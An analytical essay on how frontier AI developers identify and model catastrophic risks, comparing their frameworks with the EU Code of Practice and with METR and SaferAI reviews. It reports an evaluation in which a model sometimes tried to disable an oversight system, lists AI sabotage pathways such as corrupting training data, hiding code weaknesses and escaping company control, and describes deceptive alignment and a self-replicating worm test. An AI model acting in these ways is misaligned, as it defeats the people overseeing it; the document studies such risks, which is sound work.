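OpenAI's public threat reports show what its monitoring could find. In May 2024, it reported disrupting five covert influence operations that had tried to use its models. By October, it had counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year. These cases mostly involved influence campaigns and cyber operations. OpenAI's existing categories covered both, and the company added no new category in response.

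In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google examined about 200 cases of misuse that the media and others had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They sorted the cases by tactic and found that the most common tactics involved imitating real people or fabricating evidence. Most cases required little technical skill. Because the sample included many companies' products, it was model-independent in the Code's sense.

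The study came out in June 2024, a month after Google DeepMind's framework, so it could have influenced only later versions. Much of the misuse it described was a form of manipulation, which Google DeepMind did not add to its framework until 2025. This does not necessarily mean the company had chosen the wrong domains, because the most common forms of misuse may not be the most destructive, and a count of past cases is a poor guide to an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

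Older incidents can still help explain how such an attack might succeed or fail. Mouton and colleagues cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempts to use botulinum toxin failed because it did not understand the bacterium well enough. If ignorance stopped the cult, a model that supplies the missing knowledge could make a large difference. The Code now requires inputs such as serious AI incidents of 2026 and warning signs. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports one such warning sign, in which Anthropic blocked scientists' work because it could have supported biological weapons development.

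### Forecasts

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to forecast what their models could do. In 2023, Anthropic said it would produce an internal forecast before each training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. It described these forecasts as information for its executives and board, not as hard commitments.

A year later, Anthropic promised to include an informal forecast in each full assessment, estimating how far additional training and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities might raise its scores before the next round of tests. It called such forecasting an open research question and hoped eventually to make the forecasts reliable enough to use in risk judgements.

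OpenAI's forecasts had more direct consequences because, under its 2023 framework, a forecast that a model would reach the high or critical level could trigger the same restrictions as a test result. In OpenAI's example, staff discover a much better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The company then stops training the model until it has enough safeguards. OpenAI also planned ongoing research into how dangerous capabilities grow as models become larger.

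These forecasts concerned a developer's own models and the risks it already tracked, so they affected when the company would act but not which risks it looked for. The forecasts in the Code's list cover broader trends, such as computing use. Anthropic's 2024 estimate of average yearly AI progress was of this kind, but the company used it to define a threshold.

Developers did rely on less formal forecasts when they chose which risks to address. Anthropic focused on the catastrophes likely to arise first, and Google DeepMind focused on the most likely risk domains. Both choices depended on a view of how AI would develop, but neither company published its reasoning or probabilities, so readers cannot compare those predictions with what happened.

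Anthropic's July 2023 warning is easier to check because it included a date. About two years later, the company activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because, by its own account, it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. This fits the warning fairly well, although Anthropic called the step precautionary.

### The Code's eight methods

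The table compares each method in Measure 3.1 with the closest example from before 2025. "Clear" means a developer had used or promised something very similar to gather evidence about risks. "Partial" means the example covered only some of what the method involves, and "weak" means the example had a different purpose.

| Method in the Code | Closest precedent | Match | Effect on the choice of risks |
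|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | OpenAI's internet-only group, whose searches it recorded | Partial | None apparent |
| Literature reviews | Anthropic's use of public and commissioned research | Clear | Yes, in 2024 |
| Market analyses | Comparisons with rival models and commercial tools | Partial | Little |
| Reviews of training data | Filtering or removing dangerous data | Weak | None apparent |
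| Incident data | OpenAI's misuse monitoring; Google DeepMind's misuse taxonomy | Clear | Intended by OpenAI, but no new category followed |
| Forecasts of general trends | Anthropic's estimate of yearly AI progress | Clear | Some, through informal predictions |
| Expert interviews or panels | Anthropic's work with biosecurity specialists | Clear | Yes, in 2024 |
| Consultation of lay people | Public testing; OpenAI's separate work on "democratic inputs" | Weak | None apparent |

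The internet-only groups, which were meant to provide a baseline, are an unusual precedent for web searches because they also showed what a determined person could find online. OpenAI learned from its participants' search histories that step-by-step protocols, even for quite dangerous agents, were easier to find than it had expected.

Market analysis had a few precedents. Anthropic judged in 2023 that other companies' leading models probably posed no more risk than Claude 2. A year later it planned to use outside tests of similar models when available. OpenAI based part of its cybersecurity scale on what attackers could already buy cheaply, and one of its sample tests compared a model with commercial tools for deciphering code. The companies used these comparisons to help set thresholds or judge particular models, not to survey the market.

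Anthropic needed such surveys less because its baseline excluded rivals' language models. But a Signatory that has not studied the market will struggle to show whether a risk found through open-ended identification is specific to the most advanced capabilities.

For training data, the closest precedents are safeguards. OpenAI listed "redacting training data" among its possible mitigations, and Anthropic said it would filter the data customers used to adapt its models if it offered an automated service for this. These safeguards partly overlap with the Code's method because a developer has to inspect data before removing anything, but a developer filtering data already knows what it is looking for. The Code's example is a search for signs of poisoning or tampering, in which an outsider plants material to change how a model behaves. Such a search could reveal a danger that no one had listed.

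Members of the public had tested models before 2025. Anthropic had used crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, to attack its models, and NAVER had held a public challenge to find flaws. OpenAI's "democratic inputs" work was about public involvement in AI more generally, and OpenAI described it as separate from the Preparedness Framework. The Code's idea is instead to ask people, including vulnerable groups, how models affect them.

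The risks the developers had chosen partly explain this gap. Most lay people know little about making pathogens, so a company that tracks biological weapons has good reason to consult specialists instead. But chatbot users can describe how a chatbot has affected their sleep, friendships or beliefs. A company that consults only specialists in weapons and hacking is less likely to hear about such harms and add them to the risks it tracks.

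### Evidence that developers keep secret

Biological evidence is unusually hard to publish safely. A list of tasks that people failed without AI could show an attacker where the obstacles are, and an answer key could show how to overcome them. OpenAI therefore kept its full task list and scoring rubric private. It also based each task on a different biological agent and process, which limited what any one participant could learn about a complete attack. Anthropic called its detailed findings "highly sensitive" and published only general conclusions.

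Outsiders could check more of OpenAI's evidence than Anthropic's. OpenAI published its sample size, scores, statistical methods and raw data, so other researchers could repeat the calculations and question its interpretation. They could not tell whether the tasks covered the hardest parts of making a weapon, and that coverage determines how much a score of eight out of ten means. Anthropic published no scores from its red teaming, so readers had to take its word for how often the model gave expert-level answers. They also could not repeat the exercise with a later model to see whether the risk was growing.

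RAND caused a similar problem by not naming the two models it tested. Other researchers could copy much of the study's design, but they could not compare those models with their successors.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has exaggerated a danger to make its work seem important or played one down to justify a release. Developers can have sensitive evidence checked without publishing it. Anthropic briefed governments and other developers on its findings, and called for impartial outside organisations that could test models for national security risks and handle the results securely.

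The Code gives the AI Office a similar role, since the office normally sees unredacted Model Reports. Signatories can also show that a test is reproducible by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and methods. This should let officials examine the tasks and scoring that the public cannot see.

The exception for redactions that national security laws require could matter most for CBRN risks, since some of the relevant knowledge is classified. The Code suggests "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which testers use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Officials would then need specialist knowledge to judge how closely these tasks match the real danger. The Code's drafters warned that the AI Office needed many more highly skilled technical staff, and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

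## How were risk scenarios built and written down?

In 2023 and 2024, developers published much more about how they would test their models than about the attacks and accidents that motivated the tests. Anthropic had the most detailed definition of a threat model but kept its first results private. OpenAI and Google DeepMind explained their thresholds only briefly. Anthropic published its fullest accounts of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe only after the Code.

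### Anthropic's definition and its three steps

A threat model, as Anthropic's 2023 policy defines it, requires a good deal of detail, from the attackers and their goals to the likelihood and consequences of an attack. The statement "AI could help terrorists make biological weapons" covers only the attackers and the type of attack. To meet the definition, a company would also have to specify how the terrorists would proceed, whom they would attack and how likely they were to try.

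Writing threat models was the first of three steps. The second was identifying the dangerous capabilities, which required the company to define the current level of risk and what would count as a significant increase. The third was designing tests to show whether a model already had a dangerous capability or would gain it with further scaling.

The order matters because a company that starts with the third step may choose a test that is easy to run and only later ask what the score means. A multiple-choice biology exam, for example, shows whether a model knows textbook facts, but a high score is weak evidence of danger if the attackers' main difficulty is practical laboratory work. Even in the right order, an error in the first step carries through to the other two, so a company that imagines the wrong attacker will test for the wrong ability, however careful the test is.

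Anthropic planned to develop its biological threat models through a written report and workshops with biosecurity experts. It intended to share the parts that were useful and safe with others, such as companies facing similar deployment decisions, but not yet with the public. Readers of the policy therefore had a template but no completed example.

The definition also suits attacks better than accidents or loss of control. For autonomy, Anthropic described a model that could gather resources (through fraud, for instance), navigate computer systems, carry out coherent plans and avoid being shut down. The policy does not describe the events that would lead from these abilities to thousands of deaths.

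The autonomy tests were far more specific. In the worm task, the testers swap the model's starting machine for a new one, wait up to an hour for the worm to reach it, and then cut off the older machines and their access codes. The model passes if the worm is still running on the new machine. Another company could repeat this test from the description, but would have to work out for itself what the worm might do next in the real world.

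### OpenAI's rationales and Google DeepMind's paths

OpenAI (2023) published a "rationale for threshold" beside each of the four risk levels in each of its four categories. Most of the sixteen rationales are a few sentences long. For CBRN, they explain mainly why it matters who receives the help:

- At the medium level, a model could teach experts critical information faster, but the risk is limited because these people already have expertise and a reputation.
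- At the high level, people with basic training could create a threat. OpenAI thought this would require drastic action, especially for biological and chemical weapons, whose materials are easier to obtain.
- At the critical level, a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions of people.

These are partial scenarios. They identify an attacker and sometimes a scale of harm, but include little about what happens in between. One cybersecurity rationale is unusually concrete about the attacker, mentioning Russian disinformation groups that buy their tools and rely on phishing and other known methods. In another, a model able to break into any software could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

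The rationales explain why each level is worse than the one below, which is enough for grading. They are less useful for checking whether a test represents the danger, because that depends on which step of an attack is hardest. OpenAI called the levels speculative and expected to refine them.

The framework's two "example scenarios" describe decisions inside the company, one about a highly persuasive model and the other about a forecast of critical cyber risk. In each, a risk score goes from the Preparedness team to the Safety Advisory Group, then to the leadership and the board, and the scenario ends with an outside audit.

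Rehearsing these decisions is useful because a threshold does little good if nobody knows who must act on it. But neither example would count as a systemic risk scenario under the Code, since the risk never materialises. In the persuasion example, foreign disinformation groups appear only as potential thieves of the model, with no description of what they would tell voters or how that would affect an election. OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year, but a realistic drill would need a fuller account of what had gone wrong than the framework provides.

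Google DeepMind based its 2024 thresholds on "paths to harm" but published only a brief rationale for each. The biology path was among the clearest, because it covered the attacker, the obstacle and the model's contribution. The path for a model that rents hardware to run copies of itself was much less complete, because the company did not fully trace any of the possible harms.

### Threat-model mapping in 2024

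Anthropic had treated threat modelling as a project, but its October 2024 policy made it a condition for concluding that a model had not crossed a capability threshold. If the company could not make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models for that threshold, or did not meet the accompanying testing requirements, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

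The policy defined threat models as "combinations of actors (if relevant), attack pathways, model capability bottlenecks, and types of harms". The words "if relevant" allow for dangers without an attacker, which Anthropic needed for its new threshold on AI research. "Model capability bottlenecks" are the abilities a model would need before the threat became serious, and identifying these was part of the second step from 2023.

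The 2024 requirement was firmer than the 2023 definition but less detailed. It no longer mentioned goals, vulnerabilities or targets. Likelihood and consequences still determined which threat models to map, but the company no longer had to record them for each one.

The fullest description of an attacker is in the policy's appendix on thresholds. To decide whether a model had crossed the CBRN threshold, Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. These assumptions affect the result, because a model that saves an expert a week may be less dangerous than one that enables a beginner to succeed. Anthropic kept a more specific list of worrying CBRN capabilities confidential and planned to share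 it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

Anthropic also used threat modelling for safeguards. Once a model needed stronger protection, the company had to map how people could misuse the deployed product and how attackers might steal the model's weights. It suggested using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, to map theft. The Code's drafters chose the term "risk modelling" to avoid this cybersecurity meaning of "threat modelling".

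The company would record its assessment in a Capability Report, including its findings, its argument that the model is far enough below the threshold, and its recommendations on deployment. Threat-model mapping is part of the assessment, so the report should include its results, but the policy does not specify in how much detail. A report could contain many pages of test scores and only a one-paragraph summary of the attack the tests relate to.

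### What model documents disclosed

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with each major model, describing its abilities, limits and test results. In 2023, Anthropic promised cards that covered capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses, but it did not list threat models.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, from March 2024, reports how the model performed on tests for autonomous replication, biological risk and cyber risk. The biology tests included a trial that compared people using the model with people using only the internet, but the card does not describe the biological attack that the tests were meant to represent. It is more concrete about autonomy, where the tasks resembled those in the 2023 policy.

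OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 comes closer to a scenario because it includes a type of attacker, a sequence and an obstacle. OpenAI rated CBRN risk as medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but thought non-experts would still lack the necessary hands-on laboratory skills. Some of the test questions followed five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of an agent. But OpenAI used the stages to organise questions, and did not estimate how likely an attacker was to get from one stage to the next.

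The same card describes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. In one test, the model had a goal and learned that an oversight system might stop it, and it sometimes tried to switch that system off. This short loss-of-control scenario has a starting situation, a motive and an action, and is more complete than anything on the subject in the 2023 and 2024 frameworks. However, it was artificial, and the card did not extend it to a real-world catastrophe.

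### One scenario in each document

Suppose four people with undergraduate science degrees want to cause mass casualties in a city. They have some money and a year to prepare, but none of them has worked with dangerous organisms. They get around a chatbot's safeguards and use it to plan the attack and find out why their laboratory work is failing.

The table compares how much of this scenario each company would have recorded under its framework. It covers what Anthropic would have had to write in its internal threat models and what the other two companies published.

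| Part of the scenario | Anthropic, 2023 definition | OpenAI, high CBRN level | Google DeepMind, biology threshold | Anthropic, 2024 mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Yes | Anyone with basic training | Non-experts | Yes, with assumptions about time, money and skill |
| Goal | Yes | No | No | Not required |
| What the model contributes | In the second step | "Meaningfully improved assistance" | Missing knowledge and instructions | Yes, as a bottleneck |
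| Route | Yes | Creating the threat only | In outline | Yes |
| Target | Yes | No | No | Not required |
| Harm | Yes | No figure at this level | "Severe" | Type of harm |
| Likelihood | Yes | No | No | Used to choose threat models |

The description of the four people could serve as the scenario that Measure 2.2 of the Code requires. Risk modelling under Measure 3.3 would then set out the steps between their first question to the chatbot and the casualties, using test results and other evidence about each step.

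Some invented figures show what this adds. Suppose that without the model, the group has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan, then a 2% chance of making the agent, and then a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.5%. With the model, the chance of a workable plan rises to 90% and the chance of making the agent rises to 4%, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 1.8%.

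Better laboratory work doubles the risk, while better planning multiplies it by 1.8, even though planning improves by 40 percentage points and laboratory work by only two. A company that tested only planning would put the overall chance at 0.9%, half the correct figure. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's short rationales could not have exposed this mistake, because they do not separate the steps.

Real estimates would be much less certain. The Signatory would also have to consider how many groups might try, how many would get past the safeguards, and how many people a successful attack would harm. Even rough answers would show which assumption matters most and where another test would be worthwhile.

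This scenario would still cover only part of the Code's CBRN risk, because accidents would need scenarios of their own.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic moved towards fuller public scenarios in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR, as practice for possible future obligations.

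Anthropic's policy has required Risk Reports since February 2026. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. It must document its criteria for choosing threat models, the threat models, the evidence about its models and the safeguards in place. It then assesses the remaining risk from each threat and explains whether the benefits justify it. The 2024 policy did not require Anthropic to write down its criteria for choosing threat models.

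A Risk Report covers the company's publicly deployed models together, along with some it uses only internally. This makes it easier to describe dangers that depend on how the company works, such as one model tampering with the training of the next. It also makes a Risk Report a poor substitute for the Code's Model Report, which covers a particular model.

The first full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has four threat models: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types. The section on sabotage explains the threat, the role of AI, the possible scale and likelihood of harm, and why the company prioritizes this threat.

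Anthropic considers three reasons why a model might commit sabotage. The model might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. The company prioritizes versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms, such as from 2% to 3%.

For likelihood, the report contrasts two situations. If models cannot reliably complete complex technical tasks and people review all their work closely, serious sabotage is very unlikely. If models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight, it becomes highly plausible. The report then assesses eight pathways:

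- doing poor safety research on purpose, across many projects
- sabotaging specific safety research
- hiding weaknesses in code that future misaligned models could use
- corrupting the training data of future models
- escaping from the company's control and operating independently
- running inside the company without authorisation
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- influencing decisions within major governments

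This is much closer to the Code's idea of risk modelling than the 2023 and 2024 frameworks were. A critic can accept most of the report and still dispute one of its eight pathways or propose a ninth. METR criticised a different part in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

Anthropic has since described one of its attackers more specifically. Its April 2026 policy gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of who might develop new chemical or biological weapons, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, Anthropic was describing a programme with millions of dollars and the help of recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace the world-class specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit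 from a pool of perhaps a few hundred people. Anthropic also lowered the level of damage required to at least that of COVID-19.

The July version is easier to test than "moderately resourced" because it identifies the scarce resource. Evaluators can check whether a team with the model does as well as a team with the specialist.

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its safeguards against biological misuse, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

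In this case, Anthropic's filters matched a scenario in which the attacker is a customer, but did not cover contractors, who could reach the models by another route. Anthropic had identified a similar risk in 2023, when it listed misuse by malicious or compromised internal users among its deployment risks. A written scenario is therefore only useful if someone checks the actual safeguards against it.

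### How much detail is "appropriate"?

Since the Code sets no minimum for the number or detail of "appropriate" scenarios, the best guide is what the scenarios are for.

A misuse scenario has to make the attackers' skills clear, because those skills set the standard that testers must meet. It must also describe the route to harm fully enough for risk modelling to build on, and include enough detail for a Signatory to compare it with scenarios for a later model. "A malicious actor uses the model to cause harm" would be too vague for any of these purposes.

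The Code does not say when a Signatory may stop adding scenarios. One is unlikely to be enough for a risk that includes both attacks and accidents, or several kinds of weapon, but a company could keep adding minor variations without learning much. A sensible rule would be to add a scenario when it involves a different kind of attacker, obstacle or safeguard. By that rule, Anthropic's two threat models for chemical and biological weapons are worth separating, because a beginner and a well-funded team need different kinds of help.

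Published practice may gradually make the word's meaning more specific. If one Signatory assesses eight pathways for sabotage, the AI Office could reasonably ask another why it has only one scenario for loss of control. Outsiders would find that comparison difficult to make. For example, OpenAI says in its public framework that it develops "risk scenarios and threat models" and tests its models against them, but the document contains only risk tiers with short examples. The framework does indicate the scale of event OpenAI considers, because it defines systemic risk to include single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in its 2023 framework.

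### Who reads the scenarios?

| Record | Readers inside the company | Readers outside |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first threat models, 2023 | Not specified | Possibly companies facing similar decisions |
| OpenAI's monthly reports, 2023 | Safety Advisory Group, leadership and board; other staff, with redactions | None specified |
| Anthropic's Capability Reports, 2024 | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer and board; redacted summaries for most staff | The public, in summary, when a model is deployed |
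| Anthropic's Risk Reports, July 2026 | As above, plus unredacted copies for at least 200 staff | The public, with redactions; outside reviewers in some cases |
| The Code's Model Reports | Not specified | The AI Office; the public, in summary, where necessary |

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic would also share Capability Reports with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on changes to the policy. The board and the trust would receive the reports after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had decided to deploy a model, but before the company deployed it. They could object, but others would already have made the decision and prepared the case for it.

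Staff are better placed to notice a missing scenario because they know how people inside the company use its models. In April 2026, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. By July, it promised them only to "a large number" of employees, at least 200, while the rest would get a version with minimal redactions. Over the same period, it also promised to disclose each redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason for it.

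Outside reviewers can read material that is redacted from the public reports. The July policy requires a full external review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

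Unlike all these readers, the AI Office did not help to write the assessment and has no reason to share the company's assumptions. An in-house biologist may know exactly which attackers "novice uplift" refers to, but an official needs a written description of them. Anthropic's policy expressly requires its public Risk Reports to include threat models and the criteria for choosing them, but the Code does not expressly require scenarios in the Model Reports that go to the AI Office.

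## What have independent reviewers found?

Most independent reviewers have worked only from published policies, comparing them with one another, with British government guidance and with the way older industries manage risk. Since 2025, METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished company material.

### Twelve policies with a shared core

In August 2024, METR found the same four threats in all three frameworks it compared: biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and autonomous replication. By December 2025, there were twelve policies to compare, and METR listed only the first three threats as the most common. It listed autonomous replication among the dangers that only some policies cover, along with advanced persuasion and "deceptive alignment", in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own.

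METR summarizes each of the twelve policies without scoring them. By a rough count from those summaries, eleven policies name biological or chemical weapons, eleven name some form of cyberattack, and six name automated AI research or self-improvement. Only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA name manipulation, the Code's fourth specified risk. Only NVIDIA and Cohere, a Canadian developer, name discrimination, one of the harms that Signatories must consider in their wider search for risks.

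Nine more companies therefore added little to the range of risks, though they could read the earlier policies before writing their own.

METR organises its comparison around nine common elements, including capability thresholds, security and the conditions for halting development. None covers how a company identifies risks. This may be because the policies had little in common on the subject, but it may also reflect METR's choice of elements, which resemble the components it proposed for such policies in 2023.

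### Anthropic's first policy and the British guidance

In March 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's 2023 policy with the guidance that the British government had issued before its summit. For *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), the researchers started with 27 recommended practices, and each picked six they considered essential for reducing catastrophic risk significantly. They kept the eight that at least half of them had picked, merged two on risk thresholds, and assessed Anthropic's policy qualitatively against the resulting seven.

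The reviewers called the policy a commendable first step and approved of its narrow scope. They wrote that bias and discrimination matter, but that smaller models already cause them, whereas the policy was about dangers that come from making models more capable. The Code similarly requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

They criticized Anthropic's categories as too coarse. A "significant increase" in misuse could mean very different things for cyberattacks and for biological weapons, and would call for different safeguards. Anthropic tested the two separately, along with autonomous replication, but readers could not tell whether those three domains included every risk that should trigger stronger protection.

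Anderson-Samways and colleagues also compared Anthropic's thresholds with the limits that regulators set for industrial accidents. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, the limits range from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Anthropic's provisional threshold for its fourth safety level was the point where AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from all other sources. One estimate puts the risk of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people, without AI, at more than 1% a year. A threshold at that level would be at least 100 times higher than the most lenient industrial limit.

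The reviewers objected partly because the calculation depends on a very uncertain estimate. A company can choose whichever baseline suits it, and the baseline can change. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk without AI to 10% a year, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% before the stronger safeguards applied. The reviewers preferred a fixed limit on the risk that AI adds.

They suggested that a company name the domains it considers most important, set a date for assessing them, and keep a second list for further study. Anthropic's rewrite that October partly fits this advice, though the resemblance may be a coincidence. Anthropic did not adopt the advice on fixed limits, and its first full Risk Report, in 2026, still ranked some threats by the relative increase they would cause in the chance of catastrophe.

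### Sixty-five criteria from older industries

SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, published the most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in December 2025 and has since revised it. The assessment scores each of the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria.

The criteria come from a model of risk management that several of the same researchers had developed from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this model, a company goes through the following steps:

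1. It classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones, and models how each could lead to harm.
2. It sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. An example is a chance below 1% a year of more than $500 million in damage.
3. It pairs a measure of danger with a measure of protection. If a model scores above a certain level on a hacking test, for instance, attempts to get round its safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time.
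4. It uses its risk models to show that each pair keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance.

The company then has to put the protections in place, monitor them, and give people outside the development team the power to challenge decisions.

SaferAI divided the criteria into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 10% for barely acknowledging a practice and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI published the reasoning and quotations behind every score so that companies can dispute them.

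The table shows the results for the five developers in this comparison and the version of the policy that SaferAI scored.

| | Risk identification | Overall | Version scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% | May 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% | September 2025 |
| Magic | 12% | 11% | 2024 |
| NAVER | 7% | 10% | 2024 |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 18% | |
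| Best score on every criterion, combined | 47% | 54% | |

OpenAI scores highest for risk identification, at 32%, and NAVER, Microsoft and Cohere share the lowest score. The 32% is a weighted average of how fully and firmly OpenAI's framework describes the practices on SaferAI's list, not the share of its risks that OpenAI finds.

The bottom row combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind these scores would get 47% for risk identification, about three times the median, so companies could improve by using practices that already exist. But some of the best scores belong to companies with less advanced models, and these companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

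### The weakest items

The companies scored lowest on searching for unknown risks. Nine scored 0%, and the other three scored no more than 10%. SaferAI looked for a commitment to something like open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. Amazon, NVIDIA and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, only hinted that their tests might reveal new risks.

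SaferAI apparently gave Anthropic little or no credit here for promising to make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most important threat models. SaferAI read this as a promise to check known risks, which is the narrower of the two possible readings.

The result slightly understates developers' risk identification, because SaferAI scored the search for new risks after a model's release separately, under risk treatment. Meta got 50% for its periodic threat-modelling exercises and workshops, and 75% for its plans to add what it finds to its risk assessments, including entirely new domains. Cohere also got 50% for its monitoring. Most of the others scored 10% or less on both measures.

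Companies also did badly at explaining the risks they had left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on this. Cohere was unusually explicit, saying it excluded radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because the research on them was immature.

Scores for risk modelling ranged from 4% to 41%. Meta scored highest because it publishes threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent. In one, a model automates an entire attack on a company with up-to-date defences, from breaking into the network to finding and stealing its most valuable data, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. For biological and chemical weapons, Meta distinguishes small groups with low or moderate skills from well-resourced experts. These scenarios are much closer to what Measure 2.2 of the Code requires than the short rationales that OpenAI and Google DeepMind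 published in 2023 and 2024.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, came second with 31%. It breaks the development of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, the only example SaferAI found of a risk model published in a framework. Yet xAI had the lowest score of all for risk treatment, at 5%. A company can describe an attack well and still promise very little to prevent it.

No company published estimates of probability and severity for its risk models, and none scored above 10% for using red-teaming results to update those models. The Code requires Signatories to make such estimates and to use their test results in risk modelling.

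### What the scores can support

SaferAI graded companies on their promises, which can overstate or understate what they do. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing test results. The criteria also reward a company for having a process, however well it works, so a clear threshold could score well even if it is far too high.

Low scores also partly reflect how demanding the standard is. SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark and accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The companies never claimed that their first frameworks met nuclear safety standards, and mostly called them early or incomplete. The scores therefore show how far the policies were from mature risk management, but they are much weaker evidence that a company broke its commitments or was careless by its industry's standards.

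The scores for 2025 policies don't apply directly to 2024. OpenAI's score for unknown risks would probably have been higher under its 2023 framework, which had a dedicated team searching for new categories. SaferAI cites this as evidence that the gap has not always existed. But OpenAI added explicit criteria for choosing risks in 2025, so its overall score for risk identification could have been higher or lower under the earlier framework. Google DeepMind had not yet added manipulation in 2024, so its score for coverage would presumably have been lower. Anthropic's May 2025 version is a closer guide to its October 2024 policy. The scores for Magic and NAVER, both below the median, need the least adjustment because neither company had replaced its 2024 policy.

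The choice of criteria can also reverse a ranking. SaferAI gave OpenAI 63% for its coverage of known risks and Google DeepMind 43%, partly because OpenAI divided autonomy into several separate risks. But Google DeepMind should rank first by the Code's list, since it was the only company to cover all four of the Code's specified risks.

### What a fuller report lets an outsider conclude

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports assess the company's reasoning about particular models. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low.

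A year later, three METR researchers reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic sets out its argument there as eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide and that severe misalignment the company does not know about is very unlikely. Another claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", gets about two of the section's roughly sixty pages before the appendix. Readers can accept one claim and reject another, which they could not do with a policy containing only thresholds.

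In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that misalignment risk was low in July 2026, though only as a best guess. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about a more capable model.

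Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic gave feedback, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. The review was still less independent than a regulator's would be, because it needed Anthropic's permission.

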